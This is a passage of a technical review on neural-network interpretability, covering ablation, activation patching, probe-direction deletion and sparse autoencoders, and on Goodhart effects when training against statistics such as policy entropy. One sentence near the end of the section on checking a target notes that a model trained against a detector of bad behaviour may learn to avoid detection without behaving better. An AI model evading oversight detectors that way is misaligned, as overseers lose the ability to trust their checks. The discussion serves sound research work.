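The simplest way to remove a unit or an attention head is to set its output to zero. The drop in performance measures how much the trained network depends on that output. Because the component may never output zero in normal use, some researchers substitute its average output instead. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both the average and the variation around it, while substituting the average removes only the variation. If a unit's output always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, zeroing changes it by about 10, but substituting the average changes it by at most 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing,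 substituting the average, and substituting the output from another input as different doses of one intervention.

Researchers can also remove a single direction from a representation h. If w is a vector of length 1 along that direction, they replace h with

h − (h · w)w,

which has no component along w. They often take w from a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. The test then asks whether the network's performance depends on that direction.

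Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. If the network then produces the other input's answer, the replaced activation is sufficient to change the answer.

### What the finished network uses and what training needs

All of these tests are run on a finished network, so they can't show whether training had to produce the component. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, illustrate this limit. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, they make B more likely. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on artificial sequences with all their induction heads zeroed. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Zeroing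 an equal number of other heads had little effect.

These models clearly relied on their induction heads. But in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models trained with a separate copying component reproduced random sequences better than ordinary models did, despite having far fewer induction heads (4, compared with 13 to 15). So a model can learn to copy without most of the heads that an ordinary model relies on, if its architecture includes another way to copy.

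Testing what a network needs during training requires changing how it is trained. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment that keeps the architecture but excludes from the loss every token that an induction head could predict, 31.7% of the total. Any ability that still develops did not need the training signal from those tokens. Leavitt and Morcos put class selectivity into the training loss to test whether training needs it.

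### Backups hide a component's importance

When ablation has no effect, another component may have taken over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads contribute heavily to this prediction. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

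Removing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of both main and backup heads, because the backups compensate for a missing main head and contribute little while the main heads are intact. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. They therefore removed the main heads first and ranked the others by how much their ablation effects grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

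### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

Ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks, each 128 units wide, on three tasks that require keeping track of a sequence:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- S3: what order are three objects in after a series of swaps and rotations?
- Dyck: how many brackets are currently open?

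The networks were a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a running summary of the sequence. On Parity and S3, deleting the direction that a probe used removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. The usual conclusion would be that the networks' accuracy did not depend on the information the probe had found.

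But when Jiang trained a new probe on the altered representations, the new probe did as well as the old one. For Mamba on Parity, the score was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. This can happen when a representation holds the same value twice, as in (y, y). The first probe may use only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the rest of the network also reads y from the second number, its performance does not change.

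If the network uses the first number instead, its performance collapses even though y is still available. Similarly, on Dyck, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, while a new probe still had perfect accuracy. So neither a large nor a small drop in accuracy shows whether the network needed the information.

Jiang then used iterative projection, which involves training a probe, deleting its direction, and repeating this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have been deleted. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions, because deleting that many could do damage regardless of what they contained. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that some of the networks lost, averaged over four runs. On Parity, where chance is 50%, a network that starts at 100% accuracy and loses 97% of its above-chance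 accuracy ends at 51.5%.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 85.3% | 2.8% |
| Dyck, transformer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

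Iterative projection removed 78–98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of network and task on Parity and S3, reversing the conclusion of the single-direction test. The Dyck results show why the random control matters, since deleting 100 of 128 directions damages much of the network whichever directions they are. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore more informative.

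The exception was Mamba on Parity. In one of its four runs, after Jiang deleted 23 directions, no linear probe could recover the parity, but the network still solved the task. The network may not have needed the information at that layer, or the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

Many of the other erasures were incomplete. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read the parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, but the network had lost 96.5% of its above-chance performance. The LSTM evidently depended on the deleted directions, but its failure doesn't show what happens when the parity information is gone. In two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, deleting up to 256 directions reduced above-chance accuracy on Parity by 71% and 89%, respectively, compared with 1–2% for random directions. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4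 of the 16 runs with the pretrained models.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where deleting its direction will do the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the probe for open brackets was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where accuracy fell by 30 points.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about a component even when no other component takes over its role and no information survives elsewhere. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a simplified network whose score is the sum of its components' contributions. Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation removes its whole contribution on one input.

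Suppose a network has two components and answers "yes" when their sum is positive. On input A, each contributes 1, so the sum is 2 and the answer is "yes". On input B, each contributes −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is "no". Patching one component's value from A into the run on B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing one component on B gives −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Ablation therefore suggests that neither component is needed for the answer, even though patching either one changes it.

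Removing a component can also have an effect when patching it has none. If a third component contributed −3 to the score on every input, patching it would change nothing, because its value is always the same, but removing it would raise every score by 3.

Khemais found a similar conflict in a small transformer trained to look up the value for a key given either directly or in coded form. Patching one block's output between the two formats flipped 85% of the answers. Editing the block's weights to remove the directions that distinguished the formats still left 57% of the answers correct for the format under test.

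Even two versions of patching can disagree. Researchers can put a component's activation from an altered prompt into a normal run, or its normal activation into a run on the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two measured effects differ by an interaction term:

interaction = Y(both normal) − Y(only the component normal) − Y(only the rest normal) + Y(neither normal),

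where Y is the output. If the output is 1 only when the component and the rest of the network are both normal, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Altering the component in a normal run then has an effect of 1, but restoring it in an altered run has none. If either one is enough to produce the output, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the results are reversed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble this second case, so altering them in a normal run makes them look unimportant.

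The interaction is small when the two prompts are similar. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two versions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On a version of the Mary-and-John task with less similar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in a larger GPT-2 model. Effects also don't add up across components. Altering all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the margin for the right name by 3.68, less than altering only the 26 heads known to be involved.

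### Zeroing the wrong numbers

A large effect can also mislead, for example because of a mistake in the code. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes the heads together. Zeroing one head's 64 numbers before this multiplication removes that head. If the code mistakenly zeroes 64 numbers after the multiplication, it removes part of every head's contribution instead.

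Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in an existing program that was supposed to remove single heads. To see how much the error mattered, Huang tested all 144 heads both ways on a copying task, in which the model saw four words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth. The two versions' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

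Accuracy can hide the effect of removing a head even when the code is right. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 90% to 60%, the word is still the most likely one and accuracy does not change. Huang also used addition problems as a comparison task, but the model got none of them right, so accuracy could not fall. The logarithm of the right answer's probability can fall in both cases. For a drop from 90% to 60%, it falls by ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

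Searching 144 heads for the largest effects will turn up some large ones by luck. Huang therefore picked the top five heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the top five.

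The five heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for everything else. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage can affect all later computation. The five heads' effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but this difference was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples per task instead of 200, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2's top heads did pass this test. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured damage may come from giving the network inputs that did not occur in training.

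### Sparse autoencoder features that never activate

Many researchers now ablate sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry. Ideally each entry stands for one recognisable property of the input.

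When researchers know the true direction of a property, they often count it as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this standard on a toy network that represents 22 artificial features well in eight dimensions. Bal trained a good autoencoder, which allows four active entries at a time, and a deliberately poor one, which allows 13. For each feature, Bal presented inputs containing only that feature, zeroed the best-matching entry, and compared the effect on that feature with the average effect on the others.

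Across both autoencoders, similarity had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of this ratio, so better matches tended to have more specific effects. But in the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched entries never activated when their feature was present, so zeroing them did nothing. One of the 17 had a similarity of 0.92, above the 0.90 threshold for a successful recovery. (The abstract implies that all 17 passed this threshold, but the detailed results identify only this one.) Two entries in the good autoencoder also never activated, despite similarities above 0.9999.

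The mismatch is possible because similarity measures a property of the decoder, while the encoder determines which entries activate. Bal later retrained both autoencoders under stricter controls on numerical error. This time only 3 of the poor autoencoder's 18 recovered features never activated. Among the entries that did activate, similarity was less correlated with causal effect in the poor autoencoder (0.47) than in the good one (0.86), although the poor one needed checking more.

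An entry could be useful even when zeroing it had no effect. Some pairs of features in the toy network point in nearly opposite directions, and the good autoencoder used one decoder direction for both. Because its entries cannot be negative, the shared entry activated for one feature and never for the other. Zeroing it did nothing to the second feature, but Bal could still produce that feature by forcing the entry negative. In five such pairs, this changed the target at least 143 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

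In a language model, the measured effect also depends on where in the text the researcher makes the change. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature activates most strongly, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights. Pairs of autoencoders picked the same token for a given feature only 13.9% of the time. Differences between autoencoders in how strongly a given feature affected the output accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements. That share fell to about zero when Noël measured every autoencoder at the same tokens.

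### Three tests of a correctness direction

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined several interventions and explained how the conclusions from each differ. They trained probes on 11 language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. Given one of each, the probes scored the correct answer higher 80–97% of the time. This makes the probe's direction a good diagnostic of correctness, but the model might not use it when writing an answer.

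To test that, the team used steering, which meant adding multiples of the direction to the model's representations as it wrote. In Qwen2-7B, subtracting the direction raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and adding it lowered the rate to 52%, a total difference of 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions held out of training. Steering by the same amounts along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and along a direction perpendicular to the probe's by 0.3. These controls disturb the representation just as much, so the disturbance alone can't explain the improvement. Five other models gave similar results.

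Steering shows that changing this direction can change what the model writes, but not whether the model normally relies on it or how many directions are involved.

In the second test, Cho and colleagues erased the direction from the representations of five models, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. The drop confirms that the erasure worked, although Jiang found that deleting a single direction often fails. But the test measured the probes' accuracy, not the models' answers, so it can't show whether the models need the direction to answer correctly.

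For the third test, the team learned a small set of directions and swapped the activations along them between correct and incorrect examples, aiming to reverse the predicted correctness. They tried sets of 1 to 32 directions in five models. The best sets had one to five directions, and in four of the models 32 directions did worse. Cho and colleagues point out that only this test limits the number of directions, since erasing a single direction can defeat a linear probe even if the model's mechanism uses several.

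Only the steering experiment measured the model's written answers. A direct test of whether the model relies on the direction would erase that direction while the model writes and compare the rise in errors with the effect of erasing random directions.

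## Using a diagnostic as a training target

Researchers use ablation and steering to change part of a network and find out what it does. Developers also train networks to change a statistic, hoping to improve the network. The best-known warning against this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

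### Causal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways a proxy can fail when it is used as a target. One of them, causal Goodhart, occurs when intervening on a proxy breaks its connection with the goal. In one example, a teacher changes students' grades, which normally reflect learning, but the students learn nothing from the change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them better.

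A statistic that works well for choosing checkpoints may be useless as a training target. In the invented example with the shared cause H, S has no effect on accuracy, but networks with a high S usually have a high H too. If a developer trains 100 networks and keeps the one with the highest S, its S will be about 2.8 above average and its expected accuracy about 4.5 units above average. Adding a term to the loss that raises S by 2.8 in every network would not improve accuracy.

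A statistic that does affect accuracy can also fail as a target if training pushes it too far. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where the relation seen at ordinary values no longer holds at extreme ones. Suppose accuracy equals 4S − S². Raising S from 0 to 1 adds 3 units, and a straight line through those two points predicts an accuracy of 12 at S = 4, but the true value is 0. The developer can fix this by stopping at S = 2, where accuracy peaks, whereas in the shared-cause example no value of S helps. Ordinary training may also already provide most of the benefit, as Han and colleagues suggest for flatness.

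Over-optimising a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such large differences are relatively common, increasing the measure can worsen performance on the goal.

### Geometric targets for African languages

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) uses two statistics to compare how nine open language models represent 30 languages. Average cosine similarity is high when the representations of different tokens point in similar directions. IsoScore measures how evenly the variance is spread over all directions, with 1 meaning perfectly even. In the final layer of every model, languages with less available text tended to have higher cosine similarity and lower IsoScores.

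Models also perform worse in these languages. A shortage of text could produce both the geometry and the poor performance, just as training settings affected both effective rank and loss in small language models, so the geometry may not be the cause. Factors other than the amount of text also affect the geometry. Amharic didn't fit the trend, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script.

They then trained each model further on text in each of ten African languages. One version used ordinary training, another added a penalty on cosine similarity, and a third added a reward for a high IsoScore. Each regulariser changed the statistic it targeted and had little effect on the other. Relative to ordinary further training, the cosine penalty lowered cosine similarity by 0.15 to 0.69 and changed IsoScore by less than 0.01. The IsoScore reward raised IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.032 and changed cosine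 similarity by at most about 0.06.

The effects on test scores were small. The table shows changes relative to ordinary further training for five of the models, with scores averaged over the ten languages and over tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics:

| Model | Cosine similarity, with cosine penalty | Score (points), with cosine penalty | IsoScore, with IsoScore reward | Score (points), with IsoScore reward |
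|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.21 | −0.2 | +0.032 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.22 | +0.4 | +0.017 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | +0.1 | +0.027 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.69 | +0.1 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.23 | +0.1 | +0.009 | −0.1 |

These are also the extremes across all nine models. Ordinary further training alone added 3.3 points to Gemma 3 12B. Meyer and Buys describe the cosine penalty as a marginal improvement for larger models, with its best results in mathematics, where one of Gemma 3 12B's scores rose from 15.6% to 16.5%.

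A larger drop in cosine similarity did not come with a larger gain in score. Cosine similarity fell about three times as far in Qwen3 8B as in Gemma 3 4B, but the score rose by only a quarter as much. Models may differ in how much they benefit, but the experiment gives little reason to think that high cosine similarity kept scores low in these languages.

Meyer and Buys also conclude that separating tokens matters more than using all directions evenly, because the cosine penalty did better than the IsoScore reward. The evidence for this is weak because the reward never raised IsoScore by more than about 0.03 on a scale that goes up to 1, and a much more even representation might have given different results.

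### A margin set in advance

Results this small are easier to interpret if researchers decide beforehand how large a change must be to count. In *The norm, not the labels*, Cao and Song (2026) set a margin of 10% for changes in accuracy before running a side experiment on networks that predict how perforated plates deform under load. They added SIGReg, a regulariser that pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction.

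Over three seeds, the average error in the predicted displacements fell by 4.7% and a measure related to stress fell by 4.6%, which Cao and Song counted as no change in accuracy. They had also hoped the regulariser would separate plates with different shapes more clearly. The separation score rose by at most 0.014 in any seed, short of the 0.02 they required, so they did not adopt the regulariser.

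This null result is weak evidence about the geometry of the representations, because the regulariser acted on a learned projection of them. SIGReg's statistic on the representations themselves was 0.18 without the regulariser and 0.19 with it, where lower means closer to the target. When Cao and Song applied the regulariser directly to the representations, the statistic fell to 0.002, and both errors stayed within about 1% of their usual averages. This is better evidence that closeness to the target had little effect on accuracy, but it comes from a single seed.

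Another training target in the same project did harm. Engineers divide a plate into a mesh of small elements before simulating it, and the networks were less accurate on finer meshes than those used in training. Cao and Song added a term that penalised differences between the representations of the same plate at two mesh resolutions. They expected this to reduce the drop in accuracy on finer meshes, but the drop grew by 18% in one test and 24% in another.

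### When an uneven target works better

Equal variance in every direction is not always a sensible goal. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how actions will change an agent's surroundings in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*. A planner chooses a sequence of actions by predicting the representation each sequence would lead to and measuring its distance from the representation of the goal. The geometry of the representations therefore directly affects which actions the planner chooses.

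Suppose a state has two coordinates, which vary in the training data with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A linear encoder can give them equal variance by dividing the first by 10. One plan misses the goal by 5 units in the first coordinate, and another by 2 units in the second. The second plan ends closer to the goal, but in the representation the misses are 0.5 and 2, so the planner chooses the first. Kang and colleagues proved that this kind of mistake can persist even when the network's predictions become almost perfect.

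They let training choose a different target variance for each coordinate, with the largest at most twice the smallest. Over three seeds, this raised the success rate in all four test environments:

| Environment | Equal target | Uneven target |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87% | 93% |
| Reacher | 86% | 89% |
| PushT | 96% | 97% |
| Cube | 74% | 79% |

Each figure covers 150 trials, so the one-point gain in PushT amounts to one or two trials. Allowing more unevenness did not consistently help. In single runs, when the permitted ratio increased from 2 to 16, success rose from 90% to 94% in TwoRoom but fell from 98% to 92% in PushT.

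The target's unevenness also differs from the unevenness of the trained representation. In TwoRoom, Kang and colleagues sorted the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance. The 100th was 0.9% of the average when the permitted ratio was 1.25 and 5.4% when the ratio was 16, so by this measure the looser target produced a more even representation. The experiment supports changing the regulariser's target, but not the suggestion in the paper's title that more uneven representations are better for planning.

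### Policy entropy

Policy entropy is a statistic of a model's outputs rather than its internals, but the same question applies to it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Policy entropy is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the tokens the model writes. It is 0 if the model is always certain and about 0.69 if it always chooses between two equally likely tokens.

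In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to a problem whose solution a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group of answers, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Accuracy usually rises while the entropy of the model's output distribution falls towards zero.

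Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted this relationship with the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 49% at 0.1, and 50% at 0, which is the ceiling. The formula fitted runs with 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

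That makes entropy an excellent diagnostic in these runs, but the formula alone doesn't establish whether a developer should lower entropy or preserve it. Someone who read the formula as a causal law would lower entropy to raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues instead treat entropy as a supply that training uses up, and recommend preserving it. The curve fits both interpretations, as well as a third in which learning raises accuracy and lowers entropy without either affecting the other. The researchers acknowledge that other training setups show different entropy patterns, so the formula may not be universal.

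According to their theory, an update lowers entropy, to a first approximation, when it favours answers that are already likely. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Rewarding the likely answer might move the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 0.20. Rewarding the unlikely one might move them to 0.85 and 0.15, which raises it to 0.42. Entropy therefore partly reflects whether training has been reinforcing likely or unlikely answers.

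### Raising, lowering and stabilising entropy

Researchers have reported gains both from raising entropy and from lowering it. Cui and colleagues raised it by limiting how much training updates tokens that are both likely and advantageous. Their Clip-Cov method blocks some of these updates, while KL-Cov penalises large changes. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did once entropy in ordinary training had levelled off. It also reports that the average score on mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

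*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage longer chains of reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead uses negative entropy as the entire reward, and reports better reasoning even though the model has no correct answers to learn from.

Other methods are designed to keep entropy stable. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, found that a popular way of preventing entropy collapse could leave entropy high and volatile while accuracy stopped improving. They changed the baseline from the group's average reward to a quantile of its rewards. With their parameter K set to 0.4, the model learns only from correct answers if at most 60% of a group are correct, and only from wrong answers otherwise. This stabilised entropy and improved accuracy, which they credit to the new baseline. *Entropy Ratio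 Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains from limiting how much entropy can change between updates.

All these methods change both the entropy and how the model learns from its answers. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare methods that reach the same entropy in different ways. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many methods, and some runs happen to allow this comparison. The table shows results on five mathematics tests, with 64 attempts at each problem.

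| Training method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Random removal of some positive updates | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive updates weighted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
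| Entropy bonus to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Four methods ended with an entropy of about 0.2, but their average accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 45.7%. This 2.6-point spread is about three-quarters of the range across all the trained models. Ordinary GRPO and Clip-Cov had the same average accuracy despite a nearly twelvefold difference in entropy. Randomly removing some positive updates almost matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy at a much lower entropy. The method that adds an entropy term to the advantage was meant to encourage exploration, but it ended with slightly lower entropy than ordinary GRPO and the second-best average accuracy.

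Across the 19 trained models, the rank correlation between final entropy and average accuracy is about −0.06. The update rule seems to have mattered more than the entropy it produced. These figures come from one base model, and final entropy leaves out what happened earlier in training, when exploration may matter most. But KL-Cov did not improve average accuracy here, even though it raised entropy about as much as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, so higher entropy does not reliably improve accuracy.

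Improvement doesn't require falling entropy either. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy kept rising. That run ended with an average accuracy of 45.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO.

Entropy was much more closely related to the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. A direct effect is plausible, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to find a correct one. Whether entropy looks useful therefore depends on how developers measure success. On individual tests, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions.

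### Checking a target with a second instrument

Training on a statistic can make it unreliable as a diagnostic, even when the training does no direct harm. In the invented example, a regulariser that adds 2 to every network's S makes a bad network look healthy.

Subtracting 2 from every reading would correct this, but a regulariser rarely shifts S by the same amount in every network. If the shift varies independently between networks with a variance of 3, the variance of S rises from 1.25 to 4.25. The correlation with accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.47, and S accounts for 22% of the variance in accuracy instead of 75%. If the regulariser drives S to the same value in every network, S no longer distinguishes accurate networks from inaccurate ones.

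A developer can detect this problem with a second measurement, T, that the regulariser does not target. Let T = H + f, where f is an independent disturbance with variance 0.25. S and T normally differ by about 0.7, and improving H raises both. Raising S alone by 2 leaves T unchanged, so the gap between them becomes unusually large. The developer can then see that S has risen without the usual improvement in H.

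Cao and Song's regulariser acted on a projection. They also measured the representations directly and found that these had hardly changed. In the African-language experiment, IsoScore served as a check on the cosine penalty. If the penalty had corrected a general degeneration of the representations, IsoScore should have risen too, but it stayed the same or fell slightly in all nine models.

The second measure has to be independent of how the regulariser achieves its target. Effective rank and the participation ratio are poor checks on each other, because a regulariser that spreads out the singular values raises both whether or not the network has learned anything useful. The second measure must also stay out of the loss and out of decisions about which training method to keep, or it will become a target as well. Developers who train a model against a detector of bad behaviour face a similar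 risk, since the model may learn to avoid detection without behaving better.

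## When a statistic that is not a cause is a reliable health check

Developers can use a statistic that has no effect on accuracy as a health check, as long as they don't train on it. How reliable it needs to be depends on the decision they use it for.

The least demanding use is as an alarm within a single run. The architecture, data and training settings stay the same, so a sudden change in the statistic suggests that something has gone wrong, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check. Ranking several runs of one recipe, which may differ in random seed or in a setting such as the learning rate, is more demanding because runs with better values must also be more accurate. It doesn't matter whether the statistic or the setting causes a difference in accuracy, since the developer only wants to find the best run.

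Using the statistic to choose between training recipes is harder still. A new recipe can change the statistic, the accuracy or both, so a relation that held among runs of the old recipe may not hold for the new one.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths can take years. They often measure a marker such as blood pressure instead, called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. The marker must predict the outcome, and once the marker is known, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. For neural networks, this means that among networks with the same value of the statistic, those trained with the new recipe must be as accurate, on average, as those trained with the old one.

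In the invented example, where H drives both the statistic S and the accuracy A, S fails this test when a regulariser adds 2 to it. Among networks with the same S, those trained with the regulariser are 3.2 units less accurate on average. A valid surrogate doesn't have to be a cause, because S would pass if it measured H exactly and the new recipe changed accuracy only by changing H.

A drug can improve a marker that predicts death and still increase deaths. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

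Developers can check Prentice's criterion only by measuring accuracy under both recipes, which is the work they hoped to avoid. The statistic saves effort only if the criterion also holds for later recipes.

### Forecasting a run from its first epochs

In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, the largest test of early forecasting, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation within a few simple recipes. They then fitted decision trees to forecast each run's final accuracy from its settings and its first five epochs. The inputs included the loss and accuracy curves, the growth of the weight norm, the consistency of the gradients across batches and the share of inactive units.

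The forecasts for held-out settings were very good. The table shows R², the share of the variance in final accuracy that the forecast explained. The last column comes from a separate comparison without the settings. It shows how much R² rose when the researchers added weight-norm growth and gradient consistency to the loss and accuracy curves.

| Network and images | R² of the full forecast | Gain from internal statistics |
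|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 0.060 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.033 |
| Feed-forward network, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| ResNet-18, FashionMNIST | 0.923 | 0.030 |
| Small convolutional network, FashionMNIST | 0.948 | 0.012 |
| Feed-forward network, FashionMNIST | 0.982 | 0.005 |

The internal statistics helped everywhere, but sometimes by very little. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points. Adding the four training settings to the curves reduced it by more, from about 7.5 points to 4.0. An engineer always knows the settings, and the growth of the weight norm partly reflects two of them, the learning rate and weight decay. Some of the gain in the last column may therefore come from information the engineer already had.

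In the same group of networks, the forecast missed 19 of 289 runs that failed after the fifth epoch. Most of the missed runs had begun like moderately successful ones, then levelled off just below the required accuracy or collapsed. Naik and colleagues had deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, which makes such cases common. They trained each combination of settings only once, so the results can't show how much the outcome depends on the random seed. Five epochs is also a third of a 15-epoch run, and the forecasts might be less accurate for longer training.

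A forecast that works for one recipe can be badly off for another. The ResNet-18 forecast for CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31 points when applied to ResNet-18 on FashionMNIST, compared with 3.8 for a forecast fitted to FashionMNIST. The transferred forecast was much better at ranking runs than at predicting their accuracy. Given one run from the better half and one from the worse half, it put them in the right order 92% of the time. For feed-forward networks on CIFAR-10, the figure was only 72%.

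### Choosing runs without labels

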